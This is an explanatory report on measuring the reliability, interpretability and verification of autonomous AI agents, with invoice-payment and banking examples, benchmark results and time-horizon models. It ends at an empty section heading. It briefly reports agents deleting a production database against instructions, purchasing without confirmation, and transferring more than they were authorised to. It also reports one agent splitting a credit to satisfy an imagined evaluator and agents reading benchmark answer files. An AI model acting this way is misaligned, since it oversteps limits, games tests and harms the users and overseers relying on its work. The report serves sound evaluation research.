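# Reliability, interpretability and verification of autonomous AI agents in high-stakes work

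## Reliability, interpretability and verification: what each asks of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling software tools and acting on what they return. Companies use agents mainly to write software, and on a smaller scale to answer customers, analyse business data and handle money. Anyone who hands such work to an agent needs to know how often and how badly it fails, why it acts as it does, and whether a given action or result is correct. Researchers treat these as separate goals, called reliability, interpretability and verification. They require different methods, and an agent can meet one while falling far short of the others.

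### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and a loop to run in. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and updating. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the record of the run so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, for example to look up a supplier. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps. A person can set the agent's goal, but as the software developer Simon Willison points out, another model often does.

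A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the first instruction through every tool call to the final output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. A company that replaces either one has a new agent, and its old test results may no longer hold.

An agent's mistakes take effect directly, whereas a person has to believe a chatbot's mistake before it does any harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Mistakes also carry forward because each step builds on the earlier ones, so an amount misread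 at the second step becomes the basis for the tenth. Some actions also cannot be undone. Revising a wrong answer does not reverse a payment that has already settled.

### Three questions about one payment

A company might use an agent to pay its supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company ordered, and the goods receipt, which records what the warehouse received. Accountants call this three-way matching. If all three match, the agent issues the payment, enters it in the ledger and files a report.

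A test task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives the agent six invoices. The agent must post only those that match line by line and list every discrepancy in the rest. In one variant, a correction to a goods receipt records rejected units, so one invoice now shows the wrong quantity. In another, the accounting system returns "submitted" for the first posting, and only the ledger shows what happened to it.

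Reliability concerns how often the agent pays invoices wrongly and how serious those errors are. Frequency and severity need separate attention because an agent that overpays one invoice in a hundred by a few cents has the same error rate as one that sends one payment in a hundred to a stranger's account. Rabanser and colleagues break reliability down into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, none of which an average success rate reveals. The type of error also matters. In an invoice-screening task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), 30% of the score depends on the share of bad invoices the system catches, because missing a bad invoice costs more than holding back a good one.

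Recent tests show that the reliability of AI agents varies widely. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a wallet of digital dollars and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 tasks without a payment or budget error. Others did far worse, and results differed even within one product family. When a seller asked again for money it had already received, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. The severity of errors varied as widely in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a set of 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In five of eight attempts at one task, Opus 5.5 paid two suppliers their full outstanding balances instead of the authorised instalments, an excess of $21,320.

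Interpretability concerns the causes of an agent's behaviour. An agent that paid Supplier A may have done so because the three documents matched, because A's name resembled that of a supplier it had paid the day before, or because it followed an instruction hidden in the invoice. The payment looks the same in each case, but the company should respond differently. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish an account that merely rationalises an outcome from an explanation that yields testable evidence about why the agent behaved as it did. Here, the company could remove the hidden instruction and check whether the agent still makes the payment.

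In a development run, Rupawalla found a case in which Gemini, Google's model, had to credit a simulated customer $204. Its written reasoning included the line "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and it then posted credits of $121 and $83. The customer received the right sum. But if the written reasoning reflects what drove the choice, the agent split the credit to satisfy an imagined evaluator, which nobody could have learned from the bank balance.

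Verification means checking whether a particular action, result or system meets a specification, which is an explicit statement of what counts as correct or permitted. The specification for a payment might require that the supplier is on the approved list, the amount matches the order, and a manager has approved the payment. A checker can determine all of this from the records without knowing anything about the model. Chen and colleagues graded payments this way, matching each charge to the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's own expense report.

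### Why no goal implies another

The three models that passed 79 of 80 payment tasks show that an agent can be reliable, at least under test conditions, and still opaque. Their scores come from transaction records, which don't show why the models declined the dishonest offers. The reason matters when conditions change, because a model that relied on an accidental cue will stop performing well once the cue is gone. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

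A failure can persist after someone has explained it. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned payments and collect the processing fees. All four models that Rupawalla tested charged the fees twice, in 27 of 32 attempts, by deducting them from the credits and then collecting them again. Rupawalla traced the error to the models handling the credit and the fee as separate actions and never checking their combined effect. An engineer can use that diagnosis to design a repair, but until someone makes it, the customer typically loses $344.20.

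The value of verification depends on the specification. Another Bank-World task called for distributing $40,000 among business partners. Every attempt by every model paid out exactly $40,000, but Gemini and Grok split it wrongly in 15 of their 16 attempts, giving one recipient $165 too much at the expense of two others. A check on the total would have approved all of these distributions. An agent can also pass a sound check on every action and still be unreliable. In the single-turn tasks, the models reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions unfinished in 173 of them. A rule against wrong payments would not catch these omissions. An assurance case, the structured argument that an agent is fit for a stated job, therefore needs evidence from reliability, interpretability and verification.

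### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which establishes that the requirements capture what the users need. The usual formula, which *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* takes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, dates from 1984 and expresses validation as the question "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" In NASA's engineering guidance, verification tests compare a system with its approved requirements in a controlled environment, while validation tests put it in realistic conditions with typical users.

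The invoice agent can make a wrong payment that still passes verification. Suppose its rule is to pay whenever the invoice, order and receipt agree. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, both copies agree with the same order and receipt, so the agent pays twice and each payment passes verification. The fault is in the rule, which doesn't require that the invoice be unpaid. Sellers will exploit this gap if agents let them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, agents received 108 demands for a repeat payment and paid 52 of them.

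A faulty specification can also cause good work to be marked as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy and a better solution for the user than the test's designers had foreseen.

### What there is to check

Checks on an agent can apply to its actions, its finished work or its reasoning, and each catches errors that the others miss.

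Checking a single action, such as a transfer, before it runs is the only kind of check that can prevent the harm outright. Rupawalla audited nine tasks that required approval for a specific sum. Of 255 attempts in which an agent went ahead with the action, 41 broke the approval rule. In one of them, Gemini had authority to transfer only $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after reading that its revised request was still pending. Comparing the transfer amount with the authorized amount beforehand would have stopped it.

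The finished work is the state the agent leaves behind, together with any report or document it produces. Anthropic's guide uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish the outcome from the trajectory. The trajectory may end with the agent saying that the flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Correct final work can still hide a bad action along the way. Chen and colleagues observe that an agent can value a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing.

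An agent's reasoning is the text it writes before acting or the explanation it gives afterwards, and the computation inside the model produces both. The invoice task in *AppSci-Bench* assigns a fifth of its score to the stated reason, which must identify the right discrepancy in enough detail for an accounts clerk to act on it. A reason that is useful to the clerk may not be what caused the agent's decision.

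### What makes work high-stakes

The stakes of a task depend partly on how much harm an error could do. A wrong drug dose, for example, can kill a patient. Irreversibility raises the stakes of otherwise modest errors, because a company can correct a ledger entry in a minute but may never recover a transfer to a fraudulent account. In law, medicine and finance, professionals also owe clients a duty of care, meaning a standard of diligence, often because the client cannot judge the work. That duty remains when the professional hands the task to software.

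Late discovery is easier to overlook. In the Bank-World task with the overpaid suppliers, the models also had to update a review note. In 31 of 32 attempts, they overwrote it and lost its statement that the supporting papers were already attached. Nothing visibly breaks, and people discover the loss months later, if at all, when they need to know what the earlier reviewer had seen. Aviation regulators require manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden faults as far as is practical, because an unnoticed fault can combine with the next one.

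### Assisted and unattended use

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. If it prepares a list of payments for a clerk to approve, the clerk can catch its errors before any money is sent. If it pays by itself, every error is a wrong payment. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the same research, allows a reliability "discount" for tools whose work a person reviews.

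An agent can be less reliable when people are able to catch or undo its mistakes, and most agents so far seem to have worked under those conditions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and it could not see any review that happened outside the record. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Software engineering accounted for almost half the calls, and finance for a few per cent at most. Good results from supervised coding agents are therefore weak evidence about an agent that pays invoices overnight with nobody watching.

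### How reliable is reliable enough

A clerk who sorts documents into folders can misfile one in a hundred and do little damage. At the same error rate, an agent that pays 1,000 invoices a month makes ten wrong payments. In their essay, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the requirement for unattended, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. This range is their judgement, not an industry standard. For the agent that pays invoices, it means anything from one wrong payment a month to one in about eight years.

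Aviation has the most developed scale for setting how often a system may fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration bases the tolerated frequency of a failure on its consequences, and the agency's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the figures as orders of magnitude.

| Failure | Tolerated rate, at most | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiled office document | 1 in 100 tasks | Illustration |
| Error by an unattended agent in high-stakes work | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 tasks | Rabanser and colleagues |
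| Minor aircraft failure: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | FAA |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | FAA |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours | FAA |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | FAA |

Rates per task and per flight hour are not directly comparable, and aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted fewer than one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and divided the target equally among them. The FAA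 does not accept the calculated probability alone as proof. A manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Agents that handle money are still near the top of this table. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) found that the best of nine leading models scored 56.4% on tasks written by working accountants. In the later test by Chen and colleagues, the best payment agents failed one task in 80, but with so few tasks the margin of error runs from almost no failures to about one in 14.

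## How agent reliability is measured

Aviation regulators can set a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours because engineers agree on what counts as a failure, how airlines use an aircraft and in what conditions it flies. Classical reliability engineering relies on the same kind of agreement when it defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that no such agreement exists yet for AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, users can ask it for almost anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. The researchers therefore measure behaviour that testers can observe today, using twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

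### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most agent benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, report the share of tasks solved in a single run. Repeated runs allow two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, such as when a programmer keeps whichever version passes the tests. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, and it suits work where every attempt takes effect. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

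Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on ten tasks. One agent is steady and always solves the same eight tasks but never the other two. The other is erratic and solves each task in 80% of its runs.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | 1 | 0.36 |

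A company could give the steady agent the eight kinds of invoice it handles and send the other two kinds to a clerk, but dividing the work this way would not help with the erratic agent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs of the same task from differences between tasks, which an average success rate combines.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of a task with 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains only successes, so pass^8 is 2.2%, while pass@8 is 100% because any eight runs include at least six successes. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8% instead.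 This simpler estimate is biased, but the unbiased one is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, which makes weak agents hard to tell apart. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler estimate for that reason. Two published pass^k figures are comparable only if they use the same estimator.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². This is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

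A consistency score means little without the agent's accuracy, because an agent that always fails gets the same score as one that always succeeds. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of 15 agents solves 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. An agent that solves 74.6% scores only slightly higher, at 0.83. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical decisions, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on one type of task, and their failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

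Trajectory consistency is how similar an agent's actions are across runs, and the framework measures it in two ways. One metric compares the proportion of each kind of action in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Both metrics average these differences over pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1.

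The invoice agent might read the invoice, the order and the receipt, and then pay. In its next run, it might read the order before the invoice. The first metric gives 1 because the mix of actions is the same. The second gives 0.5 because matching the two sequences takes two substitutions in four steps. An auditor following the agent's work would notice the difference, although the payment is identical. Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out trajectory consistency for brainstorming or open-ended research, where variety helps.

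Resource consistency measures how steady an agent's cost, time and number of calls are. The score is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. An average CV of 0.2 gives a score of 0.82.

### Robustness

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9.

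Tests of fault robustness simulate breakdowns such as timeouts and server errors. Tests of environment robustness make harmless format changes, such as having a flight database return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Tests of prompt robustness reword prompts without changing their meaning, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users.

A ratio doesn't show how accurate the agent was to begin with. The tracker's least accurate agent has a perfect 1.00 for fault robustness. The formula also compares totals, so an agent shows no loss if, after a rewording, it fails five tasks it had passed and passes five it had failed.

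### Predictability

A user can work around failures that come with a warning. To test for such warnings, the Princeton group asks each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finishes a task. The group then uses three metrics to compare these ratings with the results.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The testers sort tasks into ten bins by stated confidence and compute 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |y_b − c_b|, where n_b is the number of tasks in a bin, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the bin's success rate and c_b is its average confidence. The sum is called the expected calibration error.

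Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. Its metric, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. On Princeton's *Methodology* page, a tie counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

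An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.84, on scales where 1 is best. A second agent with the same success rate states 95% confidence on the tasks it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong. Its calibration is worse, at 0.90, but its discrimination is 1 and its Brier score is 0.98. Only the second agent's confidence would help a clerk decide which payments to check.

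A review of the preprint on the open peer review site PREreview objects that the wording of a question can affect a model's self-reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most users of commercial models have no better measure, because they cannot see the models' internal probabilities.

### Safety and the overall score

Safety in this framework means limited damage when an agent breaks a rule. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. To measure harm severity, a language model grades the worst violation in each task that has one as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Risk is the probability of a violation times the average severity, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk.

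Multiplying the rate of violations by their severity can give very different agents the same risk score. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in four tasks out of 100 has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. An agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 tasks, such as wiping a database, has a risk of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that averages hide rare disasters. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit.

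The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Reaching the same outcome each time counts for one ninth of the total, as much as using the same amount of time and money. The PREreview reviewer criticises the equal weights, arguing that a bank would care far more about harmful errors than about uneven costs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton metrics but does not combine them. It requires testers to set a minimum for each metric before the runs begin, so a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another.

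### What the Princeton tests found

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require an assistant to browse the web, read files and calculate, and each has a short factual answer. The group also used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings under the airline's rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. With 26 tasks, each task shifts τ-bench accuracy by almost four percentage points.

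Each model ran every task five times. Where possible, the testers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Results still varied, partly because tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change a model's output. Agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these tests suggest.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the study, were no more reliable than their predecessors. The overall score rose slowly partly because most models were already near the maximum for handling faults and format changes, which left those parts of the score little room to rise. On the tracker, models ranging from 16.7% to 80% accuracy have overall reliability scores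 between 0.69 and 0.87. The individual metrics are better evidence of slow progress than the overall score.

Outcome consistency stayed low, meaning agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

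The high scores for fault robustness are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a real outage, because the test software resolves most faults before the agent has to handle them. In the published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls hit a fault, and the software then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls leave the agent with an error to handle. An agent that makes 20 calls has about a one in three chance of meeting such an error.

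Rewording caused more trouble than broken tools. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. Several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different web search, and every later step builds on what it finds.

Calibration, or how accurately models estimate how often they succeed, improved clearly in recent models, above all in Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well models identify the tasks they will fail, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation across the models was still charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for agents that pay invoices.

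### How the measurements went wrong

Several of the first published results were wrong, and the corrections show that a benchmark score depends on much besides the agent. The original formula for outcome consistency divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), the variance implied by its success rate p, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But the software used the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which multiplies the observed variance by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero. A task with four successes in five scored the same as one with three, so the metric effectively measured the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

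Four readers independently reported the mistake. The repaired formula divides the variance by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate, so the score becomes 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. Switching to the ordinary variance alone would not have been enough, because p(1 − p) divided by itself is always 1 and the score would still have been zero. The repaired score describes only the runs that took place, so it is too high on average for erratic agents when runs are few. With five runs per task, the erratic agent in the example would average 0.49 instead of its true 0.36, and an agent that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0.

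The GAIA results had a different problem because the agents could access the answers. The scaffold gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder containing the task's input file, which also held the correct answer. File paths contained the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Princeton's team removed the answers and the name and blocked the sites. It also found faults that had hindered agents, including a missing software component that made them fail every task with an Excel file. That fault lowered accuracy and probably raised consistency, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The team reports that the general trend remained after it fixed these problems and added newer models.

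A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton study kept only the other 26. All agents were more accurate on these tasks. Calibration improved the most of the reliability metrics, since a wrong answer key can make a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

Errors in benchmark tasks can stay hidden until agents become good enough to expose them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The paper found that 15 of the 45 tasks had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter either problem.

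A score also depends on what the grader checks. Li and colleagues re-examined 79,853 failed runs on simulated business tasks, which they had graded by comparing the final database with the correct one. In 85% of these failures, the agent finished with an ordinary closing message. In 67%, it also changed some records and received no error from its last tool call. A grader that read only the closing message would have passed most of these runs.

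### Results for later models

The newest models in the Princeton study are from the first half of 2026. Li and colleagues tested later models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, and IT and staff support, running each task 20 times. The simulated customers worded their replies differently from run to run, so the results reflect some sensitivity to phrasing as well as the agents' own variation.

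| Model | Average success | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra is more consistent. It had the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi. Kimi is the better choice for a programmer who can retry a task and keep the best result. Astra is better for a company that lets an agent change customer records unsupervised, provided the company can find out beforehand which tasks Astra fails.

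The same instability makes scores from single runs unreliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 benchmark tasks five times with an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs. Nearly a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores came from which run the benchmark happened to save.

Models are unreliable even on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which tests chatbots rather than agents, measures how consistently a model answers such questions correctly. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Models also break rules. Radar Digital's article *ShellBench* (2026) reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts, based on 53,100 runs with 12 models.

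### Would better agents make these metrics redundant?

Accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable an imperfect agent is. Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in ways that call for different precautions, and an agent that does well on a benchmark's own wording may fail when the same task is paraphrased. One objection is that developers might as well concentrate on accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

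The consistency formula shows that the objection holds only for nearly perfect agents. For an agent with average success rate a, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². At 58%, about where Astra and Kimi stand, that minimum is 0.03, so accuracy puts almost no limit on how inconsistent an agent can be. At 80% it is 0.36, the erratic agent's score, and at 99% it is 0.96. Even an agent with 99% accuracy and a high consistency score may not be dependable, because its pass^20 could be as low as 82%, which means an almost one-in-five chance of at least one failure in 20 runs.

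The objection also partly holds below that level, because the metrics are less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. An agent that states its true success rate p every time can't tell its failures from its successes, yet its Brier score is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 at a 50% success rate and 0.95 at a 95% success rate. Part of any rise in the predictability score is therefore due to higher accuracy.

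Nadgir and colleagues provide a direct test because the agents they studied had nearly reached the maximum score on a corrected version of CORE-Bench. They ran each of five agents, built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, as the sceptic would expect, though five agents are a small sample. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32.1%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Their confidence varied with the number of tool errors they met, which was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

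## Why errors build up in long tasks, and what redundancy can fix

The formula for pass^k, the chance that every run in a series succeeds, also applies to the steps within a single run. If an agent takes T steps and each has a chance e of going wrong, the probability that every step succeeds is (1 − e)^T. The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that one failure ruins the task, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

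| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps would score well on a benchmark of single steps, but it would have a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task. To finish 99.9% of such tasks, it would have to make no more than about one error in 100,000 steps.

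### Time horizons

Testers can rarely count the steps in a real task, because two agents may take different routes to the same result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how these horizons are measured. METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

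A task in this sense can't be split into independent parts. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, an agent that pays 100 unrelated invoices does 100 short tasks, and a mistake on one need not affect the next. Finding out why a year's accounts don't balance is one long task, because each correction can expose another error.

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error of roughly a factor of two. The newest measurements, from November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people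 on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the length of any given horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

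A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give six identical results. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which METR (2026) later raised by 55% on a larger set of tasks.

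### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR reports horizons for 50% and 80% success. A 99% horizon would be more useful to a company planning unattended work, but measuring one would take many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and makes it hard to measure how long people take on them. Faulty tasks would also matter more, because even a perfect agent would score only 99% if one task in 100 had a wrong answer key.

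Models occasionally fail very easy short tasks, and those failures distort the fitted curve by flattening it. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another irregularity in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A company may therefore gain little reliability by restricting its agent to five-minute jobs instead of 25-minute ones.

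### Half-lives and falling hazards

No one has measured the 99% horizon, so estimates of it depend on a theory of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. Ord assumed that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is the same for every minute the task would take a human. An agent's success rate then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

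The exponential curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, though it has one parameter instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, that determines how the hazard changes during a task. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^((t/h)^k). The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people.

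Rearranging the formula gives the longest task an agent can complete with probability p, which is h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k). The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
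| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard gives the agent a lower success rate on short tasks than a constant hazard would, but a higher one on long tasks. On a 40-hour task, the agent in the table would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard and 20% with the Weibull model's falling hazard. A person with the same 50% horizon and a k of 0.37 would succeed 31% of the time.

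METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's, or about 10 minutes instead of half a minute in the example. This multiple can't hold for every model, because METR fits each one with its own slope. Opus 4.6 has a shallow curve, with a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and little more than an hour at 80%, so METR's formula gives it a 99% horizon well under a minute. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in theory, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

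Faisal reports a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Astra. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes under a constant hazard and two minutes under the Weibull model. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success at a given task length nearly two years after reaching 50% under a constant hazard, and about three years after under the Weibull model.

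### Errors that breed errors

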